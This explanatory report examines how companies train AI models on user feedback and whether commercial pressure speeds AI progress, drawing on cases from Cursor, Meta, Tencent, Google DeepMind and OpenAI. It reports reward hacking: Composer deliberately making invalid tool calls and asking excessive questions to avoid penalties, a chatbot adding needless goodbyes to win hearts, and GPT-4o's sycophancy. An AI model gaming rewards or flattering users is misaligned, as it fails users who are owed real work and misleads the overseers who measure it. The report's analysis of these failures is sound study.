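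### Composer's two reward hacks

Composer acts on a user's computer through tool calls, which are structured commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor at first discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, so these calls could never earn a negative reward. As a result, Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task.

Suppose, for illustration, that success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of success. An honest attempt would earn 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. A broken call would earn 0, because Cursor threw those examples away, so Composer would score better by making a broken call than by trying. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples.

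The second hack was harder to recognise because it involved asking the user questions, which Cursor wants Composer to do when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. The reward did not discourage excessive questions, and the share of responses in which Composer edited code would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not intervened. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward to keep the editing rate stable.

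Composer, a coding agent, was avoiding bad scores by doing nothing useful. The reward for Tab, an autocomplete model, is deliberately zero when it makes no suggestion, because programmers often don't want one. But someone who asks an agent to fix a bug wants it fixed, and the same zero lets the agent avoid a bad score without fixing it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk in real-time training than in simulation, but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users notice when they don't get what they asked for. The researchers describe each attempted hack as, in effect, a bug report.

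This is partly convincing. Users do provide a check that a simulation lacks, but only if their displeasure reaches the reward, and in both of these cases it did not. Cursor found the excess of questions because someone was watching the editing rate and its engineers knew that a fall was a bad sign.

### Ratings and reactions

A thumbs-up button gives a company a direct opinion from the user, but few people press it. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted with the online marketplace eBay, examined the feedback forms in 32 AI products. Common problems included hard-to-find forms, unclear wording and little attention to what users would gain by responding. Even when a thumbs-down button is well designed, the company can't tell from a click whether the answer was wrong, too long or rude.

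In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta tested whether it could train on the hearts that people can add to messages from its Meta AI chatbot, even though only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts correlated more strongly with users returning. When the share of a new user's messages that received hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and people who already liked the chatbot may have given more hearts.

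The researchers trained a scoring model on a million examples to predict whether a response would get a heart. They then used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts. The average scores closely matched the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in A/B tests, with a correlation of 0.95, so Meta could estimate how users would react to a new version before any of them saw it.

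Next they trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. The helpfulness and safety rewards had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three, and the heart reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They compared the versions in a live test with at least a million prompts in each arm.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
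|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The last column shows a reward hack. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" in them were twice as likely as average to get one. The version that gave hearts the most weight began saying goodbye when users weren't leaving, sometimes several times in a row. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions.

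Training on heart reactions mainly made the chatbot more cheerful. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The scoring model was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes marked down correct refusals, and the researchers recommend using it only alongside separate checks of accuracy, helpfulness and safety. Such ratings can also encourage sycophancy, as they did with GPT-4o.

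The test also shows how much traffic a rare signal requires. With a normal rate of 0.1%, the formula above gives about 204,000 prompts per arm to detect a 28% increase, but 1.7 million to detect a 9.7% increase. Meta's statistical calculation used a million per arm, so the 9.7% increase was only just significant (p = 0.034). The calculation also treated each prompt as independent, although Meta had assigned whole users to each version. The 28% gain is very likely real, but the 9.7% gain is less certain than its p-value suggests.

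### Learning from what users do next

Implicit signals come from ordinary behaviour, such as keeping an edit or rephrasing a request. They are far more common than ratings because users don't have to do anything extra. In some products they also include a correction, since a programmer who dislikes a suggestion often replaces it with something better.

The Chinese technology company Tencent used those corrections to train the autocomplete model in its coding assistant, CodeBuddy. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. When CodeBuddy makes a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the cursor. It tracks the code between those two sections until the programmer moves on, then treats the final version as what the model should have suggested.

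The raw result is messy. The programmer may have written 20 more lines before leaving, so another AI model cuts the text down to the piece needed at that moment. A further check removes broken code, passwords and personal information. It also looks for moments when it would have been best to suggest nothing. The researchers kept one of these empty examples for every ten others, because too many made the model trained on them less likely to suggest anything.

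Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's own developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. These are monthly figures, so other changes during the period may have contributed. Outside users also accepted a larger share of the new model's suggestions (37.6%) than of the old model's (25%).

CodeBuddy had over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who each made an average of 273 requests a day. Its main training set had only 50,000 examples, equal to less than 2% of a single day's requests. The team improved the model mostly by getting better at choosing and cleaning examples. It trained the model on stored logs to imitate the corrected code, and did not need Cursor's five-hour cycle.

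Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a programmer's final code is sometimes a quick fix. If programmers often leave a shortcut in place because they are in a hurry, the model will learn it.

### Learning from written complaints

Chatbot users often say what was wrong with a response, and researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from that. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in two public collections of conversations and tested whether its content could improve a model. It helped on short, human-written benchmark questions, but not on longer and more complex ones.

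Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is useful but that the usual tests miss its value. They asked models to revise faulty answers with or without the user's comment. In 1,000 cases from real conversations, including the comment raised the share of revisions that addressed the problem from 70% to 89% for a larger model and from 26% to 53% for a smaller one.

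In cases where only the revision that used the comment had fixed the problem, an AI judge asked to choose the better revision picked the fixed one just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Revisions made without the comment tended to improve the style, and the judge seemed to prefer this to a correction. Judges were also less accurate on problems they could not have fixed unaided. A company that uses AI judges to decide whether feedback is worth collecting could therefore throw away its most useful data.

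The figures from real conversations call for some caution because the researchers counted a revision as successful if it addressed the user's comment, which favors a model that has read the comment. Human judgments also agreed only weakly with those of the AI model that graded these revisions. The evidence is better for errors that the researchers planted, because they knew the right answer. For these errors, the comment raised the success rate from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one. All of these experiments tested revisions of single answers and involved no training, so they do not show whether the improvement would carry over to new conversations.

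The planted errors also give a rough idea of how useful a thumbs-down is. Telling the model only that something was wrong raised its success rate by about 3 to 10 percentage points, while explaining how to fix the problem raised it by 9 to 32 points.

Much feedback should not change the model for everyone. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is adding a requirement, not correcting a mistake. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an AI model to sort real user comments, and it classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to all users who ask the same question.

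Li and colleagues propose a way to train on this mixture. Their system splits each comment into parts and compares each part with the original request. Some parts are corrections that any good answer would need, such as fixing a wrong fact. Others are preferences that suit this case, such as explaining something with a cooking analogy. The rest, such as a new request for a poem, can't be used to improve the answer. In comments from real users, about 19% of the parts were corrections, 43% were preferences and 38% were unusable.

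The corrections change the model's default behaviour. The preferences train a separate add-on that checks each new answer and either leaves it unchanged or suggests a change. On a test with simulated feedback, this method raised the average score of a 14-billion-parameter model from 49.8 to 53.2. Training the default behaviour on both corrections and preferences raised it to only 51.1.

With real feedback, the same model improved by nearly 4 percentage points on a test of following instructions but did not improve on a test of knowledge and reasoning. GPT models had written the answers in the real conversations, so the data was entirely off-policy, but the model still learned something from it.

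### Turning failures into tests and training tasks

A company can also recreate a task its model failed and have later models attempt it. For Tern, the invented coding assistant that rewrote tests, researchers need the user's request, the code as it was at the time, the tools Tern could use, and a way to check the result, such as a hidden copy of the original test.

A test made this way stays useful for longer than a rating because the team can run it on every new version of the model, while a rating describes an answer from only one version. If the team also uses the same situation for training, it needs other cases for testing, because the model may learn to pass that one and still make the same mistake elsewhere.

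A collection of failures does not show how common each one is. Users complain about some problems much more than others and may not notice the worst ones, so a team that works only from complaints will tend to fix what annoys people.

### Which signals need an integrated arrangement?

Live training like Cursor's is very hard without combining research and product work. The team needs control over what the editor records and how quickly a new checkpoint reaches users. It also needs permission to release several times a day, or a release process that is mostly automatic. Two separate companies could agree to all this in a contract, but they would then be sharing data and release decisions, so their work would still be integrated, though under separate management.

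Most of the other signals can pass between separate teams.

| Signal | Main weakness | Could separate teams use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, such as thumbs or hearts | Rare, and give no reason | Yes, as a dataset or a scoring model |
| Reactions used for live training | Go out of date within hours | Only if they share data and can release quickly |
| Users' corrected versions | May contain shortcuts | Yes, as a cleaned dataset |
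| Written complaints | Often apply to one person | Yes, if the conversation comes with them |
| Failures rebuilt as tests | Do not show how common the problem is | Yes, and they remain useful for later models |

Cursor has used data from its product to train a model with another company. In July 2026, before SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, Cursor announced Grok 4.5, which it had trained jointly with SpaceX's AI unit, SpaceXAI. The training data included trillions of tokens of interactions between programmers and Cursor's agents.

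Separate teams can still lose information when they hand data over. Cursor's first reward hack depended on its pipeline discarding examples with broken tool calls. A research team that received only the cleaned dataset would not have seen those examples and might have concluded that Composer was doing well. Somebody has to understand both how the product records data and how the reward uses it, which is easier when the people responsible for each talk regularly.

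The advantage of a fast loop may shrink as agents take on longer jobs. Users currently react to Composer's suggested edits within about an hour. Cursor expects future agents to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. The feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because users will be judging finished work. If a reaction takes a day to arrive, releasing a new checkpoint every five hours brings less benefit.

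Consent and contracts also limit which data a company can use. Some of the most useful records contain a customer's private code. In the weeks before SpaceX's AI unit launched a personal agent in August 2026, the Cursor engineers developing it found a potential problem with data, which The Information covered in *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. A customer who has let Cursor see its code has not necessarily agreed to let another company train on it, even one that is about to merge with Cursor.

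The company that supplies a model may also object to its answers being used for training. Cursor's users can choose models from other companies, including OpenAI, so the logs contain those models' answers. In August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor. IDC (2026), a market research firm, noted that the answers could be valuable training data for Grok, SpaceX's competing model. OpenAI reversed the decision in December under a new deal with SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Grok Build is the new name for Cursor's product.

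## Does commercial pressure make models improve faster?

Cursor, Meta and Tencent each used their customers' behaviour to improve a model, at least by the measures they chose. Executives who favour combining research and product teams usually go further and claim that commercial pressure speeds up AI progress as a whole. They argue that users supply information that laboratories lack, revenue buys computing power and staff, and rivals force a company to set priorities and meet deadlines.

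Each part could be true without the others. For example, ChatGPT had a million users before it earned any revenue, and a laboratory with a rich backer can buy chips before it has any customers.

### The case for building AGI through products

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, has made the argument most fully, in a series of interviews. One from November 2025, which Google's *Be in the know of what's next* lists as "This Is How We Are Going to Build AGI", covered areas where Gemini needed work, including following instructions, using tools and serving people in more countries. People notice these abilities mainly when they try to get something done with a model, so a product is a natural place to find out what is missing.

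In the May 2026 conversation that The Transcript Desk published, Kavukcuoglu said that "you don't want to build intelligence in a black box", because people have to use a model before researchers can understand what it needs to do. Another of Gemini's leaders compared this to Search, where Google has long studied people's behaviour to find where its results fall short. Logan Kilpatrick, the host, added that researchers who stay "in a bubble" and work towards benchmarks end up with a model that is good at benchmarks.

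After taking over DeepMind, Kavukcuoglu described Gemini as moving from giving answers to getting things done for users (Montti, 2026, *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent*). By November he was saying that there would never be a benchmark for AGI, and that people would instead recognise it by whether they let AI products make decisions for them (Schock, 2026, *Deepmind*). On this view, a laboratory needs products to tell how close it is to AGI.

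Defining progress as people relying on a product makes it harder to test the argument that products speed up progress, because progress then requires a product by definition. Improvement can also be measured without customers, for example by whether a model can prove harder theorems. The argument is more interesting if products also speed up progress on measures like this.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, has said that real-world deployment "strengthens our science by accelerating feedback, learning loops and rigour". He was replying to a February 2026 Financial Times investigation, which appeared in The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* and described researchers who felt that products had crowded out their work.

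### How much do users add?

Users clearly supply some useful information. Cursor trained on users' reactions and found small improvements in an A/B test. Users also help with measurement, which one of Gemini's leaders called "incredibly hard" because a company needs metrics that its users agree with. It is less clear how much of a frontier model's improvement comes from users.

Economists have studied a similar question since Kenneth Arrow's *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). Aircraft makers had noticed that the labour needed to build the Nth airframe of a given type was roughly proportional to N^(−1/3). Each doubling of total output therefore cut the labour per airframe by about 21% (2^(−1/3) ≈ 0.79). Arrow built a theory of economic growth on the idea that people learn by trying to solve the problems that come up in production. One of his examples was the Horndal ironworks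 in Sweden, where output per hour of work rose by about 2% a year for 15 years without new investment.

Kavukcuoglu's argument resembles Arrow's, but the airframe formula also shows how quickly the benefit can shrink. Halving the labour needed per airframe takes eight times the total output, and halving it again takes 64 times the original total. Arrow noted that people learn less and less from repeating similar problems. He also acknowledged that his theory left out research and education, which are meant to speed up learning beyond what happens on the job. His theory gives a reason to expect that a company will learn from its products, but not that it will learn more from them than from research.

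Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright examined companies that learn from customer data in *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023). A company can use one customer's data to serve that customer better, as when a chatbot remembers somebody's diet. It can also pool data from many customers to improve the product for everyone. In their mathematical model, a company's advantage depends on the shape of its learning curve and on how much data it and its competitors already have. In an earlier Harvard Business Review article, they gave the example of smart thermostats, which need only a few days to learn a household's preferences, so a new competitor can catch up almost at once.

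If, for example, a chatbot's quality rose by one point with each tenfold increase in users, a company with a billion users would lead one with ten million by only two points, and a research idea worth three points would put the smaller company ahead. If quality instead rose in proportion to the number of users, the smaller company would have almost no chance of catching up. Nobody has published a learning curve for a frontier model that shows which case is closer to the truth.

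How much a product helps improve a model depends on what people use it for, as well as how much they use it. Recipe requests in a chat app, for example, teach Google very little about how to repair a large program. The Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users in August 2026, according to Pichai and Hassabis, yet Cai reported that Google's next flagship model lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding in the company's internal tests.

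### Progress without user feedback

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, had little product business when it published *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. In the paper's R1-Zero experiment, researchers trained a base model by reinforcement learning on problems with answers a computer could check, such as mathematics and programming. The training used no user feedback. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the model's average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

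R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, faults that its mathematics score did not measure. DeepSeek added examples of readable answers and further training to make R1, the version it offered to the public. This fits Kavukcuoglu's point that a model needs more than high scores, although DeepSeek's researchers could spot these faults themselves.

Recent evidence from the largest laboratories also suggests that progress has sources other than users. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Algorithmic progress means designing and training models in ways that get more out of the same amount of computing. Researchers can test such an idea without customers by training small models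 with and without it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's record of how well its base models predict unseen code from the company's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) reports that the prediction error, called the loss, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. User ratings do not obviously explain the change, because companies normally train on them after pre-training.

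Users may still have contributed indirectly. A company can add records of product use to a model's training data, as Cursor and SpaceXAI did with Grok 4.5. Coding agents that improved through use may also help researchers find better algorithms. But neither Kaplan nor METR offers evidence that users caused the gains.

Google's researchers have described similar improvements. One Gemini leader said in May that current models are not much bigger than those of three or four years ago but are far more capable. Another said that each new generation of Flash, Google's smaller and faster model, tends to match or beat the previous generation's larger Pro model. Google does this partly through distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs.

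One speaker in the same group estimated that people learn about a thousand times more efficiently than models. A person may hear a billion words in a lifetime, while a model trains on trillions. Closing a gap that large probably depends more on new training methods than on collecting more feedback.

### Money for chips and researchers

Frontier research is expensive, and companies with large businesses can spend far more on it than a university can. Google planned to spend as much as $205 billion in 2026 to support its AI ambitions, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). That covers much more than research, including data centres to run Google's products. Demis Hassabis told Fortune that commercial success is vital for DeepMind to keep offering free public resources such as AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes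 of proteins.

Customers have not paid for all of this research. Reuters reported in October 2025, citing The Information, that OpenAI had revenue of about $4.3 billion in the first half of the year and spent $6.7 billion on research and development. That revenue would not have covered the research even if serving customers had cost nothing. Investors made up the difference because they expected the business to grow.

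Revenue therefore matters partly because it helps persuade investors. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its base offering was about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without releasing a product, so investors will also fund research alone. But Anthropic's offering was far larger, and its products probably contributed to the difference.

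Most of the computing this money buys goes into experiments and other research work rather than the models people use. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and about $2 billion on running models for users. Less than half of the research computing went into the final training runs of released models.

By a rough calculation, a training run uses a small part of a research budget that runs to billions of dollars. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train. On Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, this costs around $140 million.

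Kaplan nevertheless called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to find out which algorithms work, so a company with more money can try more ideas at once and test the promising ones at a larger scale. This is probably the best argument that money matters, and it holds even if final training runs are fairly cheap.

A laboratory can fund AI research without selling AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for the laboratory through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. He said in a 2024 interview that money had never been its problem, but that restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China were. The $5.6 million training cost of DeepSeek-V3, sometimes cited as evidence that frontier research is cheap, covers only the final training run, not the research and experiments that came before it.

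Products also use some of the computing power that their revenue pays for, because a chip can't run an experiment while it is answering a customer's question. *谷歌AI人事动荡* (肖, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the August reshuffle, traces DeepMind's conflict with Google's cloud business to the company's strategy of trying to lead in chips, cloud computing, models and applications at once. DeepMind is supposed to be the engine for the other divisions, but it competes with them for resources.

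In October 2026, Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day after its spending plans alarmed investors, according to the Chinese news service 财联社's *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026). The company had generated large amounts of cash for years and was now using it up. If its AI products don't earn enough, commercial pressure could eventually force it to cut research.

### Rivals, priorities and deadlines

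In December 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI over the need to improve ChatGPT. Google had just released Gemini 3, which impressed competitors and beat OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks. Google could put new models straight into products that already had a huge audience, as OODA Loop noted in its summary of another Kavukcuoglu interview. Anthropic's Claude was also getting better at writing code.

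OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks after declaring an emergency. Fidji Simo, who then ran its applications business, told reporters that the extra resources had helped but that the model had been in development for many months. An emergency can help a company finish a model it has already started, but ten days is too short to develop a new frontier model. Any effect on research would take longer to appear.

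The Financial Times investigation suggests that OpenAI's priorities were changing more broadly. Ten current and former employees said the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits, and several people said those working on other kinds of models often got none, or too few to test whether an idea worked. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected, and OpenAI closed some other projects.

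Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 after seven years. He wanted to work on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to him said OpenAI's leaders had rejected his requests for more staff and computing power. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, reportedly thought the company's existing language-model architecture was more promising than Tworek's approach.

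Chen rejected the claim that OpenAI had turned away from long-term research. He said that such research still received most of the company's computing and investment and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. Both accounts could be true, because a company can spend most of its computing on long-term work and still spend nearly all of it on language models, leaving little for people who want to try something else.

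The departures don't show that OpenAI made a mistake. Every research organisation has to turn down some proposals from good researchers, and Pachocki's objection was scientific as well as commercial. Later events give his view some support. OpenAI's pretraining results improved rapidly in 2026, and the company found it could apply its general-purpose models directly to robots.

It is much harder to measure what OpenAI may have lost, because no failed product or bad test score would show that continual learning could have worked with more computing power. One of Gemini's leaders also saw this gap, saying in May that he had expected more progress on continual learning by then. Companies competing to improve the same kind of model may improve it quickly but leave other approaches largely untried.

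Older research on company organisation partly supports this worry. In *R&D, Organization Structure, and the Development of Corporate Technological Knowledge* (2004), Nicholas Argyres and Brian Silverman compared large companies that ran research centrally with companies that left it to their business divisions. Centralised research was associated with inventions that had a larger and broader impact on later ones, as measured by patent citations.

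One explanation is that a division pays for research that helps its own products, while a central laboratory can work on ideas useful to many divisions. But companies that want broad inventions may also be more likely to centralise research, so the study doesn't show that the structure caused the difference. The study's distinction also doesn't fit Google neatly, because DeepMind is a central laboratory that serves the whole company but also runs products of its own.

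Economists have also found some evidence that competition drives innovation. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in *Competition and Innovation* (2005) that British companies patented most at intermediate levels of competition. They explained this by arguing that companies level with each other innovate to pull ahead, while those far behind have less to gain from trying. The leading AI companies have stayed close enough to overtake one another, so rivalry may well be encouraging them to innovate, though patents from earlier industries are only a rough guide to AI research.

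Competition gives companies a reason to improve their models only if better models win customers. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was turning its technical lead into "platform lock-in" and that user behaviour now protected it more than research did. By contrast, Kavukcuoglu told an interviewer in November 2026 that people quickly move to better-performing products. If Xiao is right, a company with hundreds of millions of habitual users can fall somewhat behind without losing many of them.

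### Google after the merger

Google seems to offer a test of whether commercial pressure makes models improve faster, because it moved the Gemini app team into DeepMind on a known date and its later models clearly rose and fell in quality.

| Date | What changed at Google | How its models compared with rivals' |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The Gemini app team joins DeepMind | Trying to catch up with OpenAI |
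| November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 | Briefly ahead |
| April 2026 | Sergey Brin urges DeepMind staff to move faster | Behind again |
| August 2026 | Kavukcuoglu takes over DeepMind | Behind, with a flagship model delayed by two months |
| October–November 2026 | Google releases four Gemini 4 models | Challenging Anthropic for the lead |

The first year looks good for the merger. Thirteen months after the app team moved, Google released Gemini 3 and put it into several products the same day (Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*). In a February interview with Fortune (2026), Hassabis described a new "golden era" at the company. According to 肖, Hassabis had said that DeepMind needed a year to a year and a half to learn how to work as Google's "engine room", which could explain why the benefits took time to appear.

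New models from Anthropic and OpenAI then overtook Gemini, and Google delayed its next flagship by two months because of weak results in internal tests. 肖 reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro missed release dates in June and mid-July. Google released two smaller Flash models in the meantime, but 肖 judged them weaker than the best models at the time from DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories. In September Kavukcuoglu conceded that Google's models were "a little bit below the frontier", according to TechFeed's summary of an article by The Decoder.

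Google then released four versions of Gemini 4 (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) in about 50 days. 财联社 described them as a strong challenge to Anthropic on industry benchmarks. Neon, a mid-priced model, set records for daily use in the Gemini app and in Antigravity, Google's coding product. Kavukcuoglu would not give user numbers and said it was too early to draw conclusions about market share.

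The app team stayed in DeepMind throughout, so the merger alone can't explain why Google rose, fell and recovered. The merger may still have helped the whole time, while other causes produced the swings. Four people told Cai that Google had fallen behind because of lingering structural problems, nearly two years after a reorganisation meant to make development more efficient.

A company's rank among its rivals is a poor measure of how fast its own models improve. Gemini could have improved at the same rate before and after the merger and still lost its lead because Anthropic's models improved faster. The merger's effect is the difference between how good Gemini is and how good it would have been without the merger, which can't be worked out from a ranking.

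The effect of the new reporting lines on Gemini is hard to separate from the effects of other changes at Google during the same period, any of which might have mattered as much. Google made several other reorganisations, spent heavily on data centres and lost several leading researchers. Brin, Google's co-founder, took a more active part, and Hassabis told Fortune that he had been "in the weeds, programming".

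The timing of the August 2026 change also makes its effect on the models hard to judge. Gemini 4 came out soon after Kavukcuoglu took over, but Hassabis had already praised its progress in the note announcing the handover. The change followed unusually bad results, so some improvement might have come without it.

Google could run a better test with its own records, because Gmail stayed outside DeepMind when the Gemini app moved there in October 2024. Google could compare how long it took to fix similar model faults that users of each product reported before and after the move. If repair times fell much more for the app than for Gmail, that would be good evidence that the merger helped. It would not prove that the merger made Gemini more capable overall, which is harder to test.

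Kavukcuoglu has given a different explanation for Google's recovery. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in DeepMind's growing capabilities. It describes this as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. In May, he had predicted that within a year researchers would be relying on models to improve parts of Gemini.

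A few days before the News International report, Schock summarised Kavukcuoglu as saying that recursive self-improvement was still some way off. The two accounts may differ because people use the term in different ways. Some apply it to the kind of help AI agents already give at DeepMind, where they plan and evaluate some experiments for future Gemini models but people still direct the research. Others reserve it for systems that improve without human intervention.

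This explanation gives some support to the claim about rivalry. In April, as Anthropic pulled ahead with a preview of its Claude Mythos model, Brin told hundreds of DeepMind employees to move faster. One of Cai's sources said Brin also used his influence to direct resources to recursive self-improvement. If Kavukcuoglu is right about what drove the recent gains, pressure from a rival may have helped Google move resources to the right work. But researchers had their own reasons to pursue recursive self-improvement, and a few months at one company can't show how much Brin's push added.

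### Which claim has the best support?

The claim that users supply useful information is the best supported. Companies have trained models on user behaviour and compared them with other versions in live tests, and some results improved. Nobody has run a comparable test of the effects of revenue or rivalry. But the measured gains from training on user behaviour are small, and much of the recent progress in frontier models seems to have come from better algorithms.

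Money may well have contributed more, because it pays for the experiments that produce those algorithms, but it's hard to say how much of its effect is due to product revenue. The claim about rivals is the weakest because, although rivalry plainly changes what companies work on, there is no record of what they would have discovered without it.

Only the claim about users gives a company much reason to combine its research and product teams. A company can face pressure from customers and rivals without combining them, as OpenAI does with the two teams under separate managers.

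## What goes wrong when models are trained on what users like?

People often like being agreed with, so a model trained on their approval can learn to flatter them. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. OpenAI had used users' approval as a reward in training, and then decided to release the update because users liked it in tests.

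### The version that won its A/B test

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on its users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed side by side millions of times a day. Staff called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on a public website that ranks models by users' votes. Some employees warned that training too heavily on users' choices could make the model unsafe.

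The product team also tracked how often people came back. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said that tracking use was controversial when OpenAI began it in early 2023, because researchers cared more about whether a demonstration was impressive. By April 2025, the share of users returning each day or week had become an important measure of success. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported this in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, after interviewing more than 40 current and former employees.

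For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In the A/B tests that followed, users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees.

The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a reward signal. It also changed how the model handled memory and gave it fresher data. OpenAI later explained that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had probably weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

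Before the release, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talked to HH at length and said that it felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some testers found the model "slightly" off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing.

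According to both accounts, expert testers had doubts, and OpenAI released HH anyway because users in the A/B test liked it. The testers had no score to support their objection. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its published rules for models included avoiding sycophancy and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and it told one user who asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. On Sunday night the company changed the instructions it sends to the model with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

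The previous version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. But OpenAI did not want to go back further, because GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding. A checkpoint contains both a model's abilities and its personality, so restoring an older personality would have meant losing those gains.

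### How approval can outweigh accuracy

OpenAI has not published the weights it used, but a simple example shows how several harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose an accurate answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and quality has the rest, the totals are:

- accurate answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w
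- flattering answer: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer wins when 0.6w is greater than 0.2, where w is the weight given to approval, so it wins when w is more than a third. Suppose approval starts at 20% of the weight, and two teams each propose a change that adds 8 percentage points. With either change alone, approval has 28% of the weight and the accurate answer wins by 0.716 to 0.684. With both, approval has 36% and the flattering answer wins by 0.708 to 0.692, which testing each change separately would not reveal.

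Reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a standard form of this training, which raises the model's reward while keeping it close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high-reward answers, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

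If approval has half the weight in the example, the flattering answer scores 0.75 and the accurate one 0.65. Suppose the model originally flatters 20% of the time, or odds of 1 to 4. Training multiplies those odds by e^(0.1β), where β is the amount of training pressure. With the same reward, the model flatters about 40% of the time when β is 10 and 83% of the time when β is 30.

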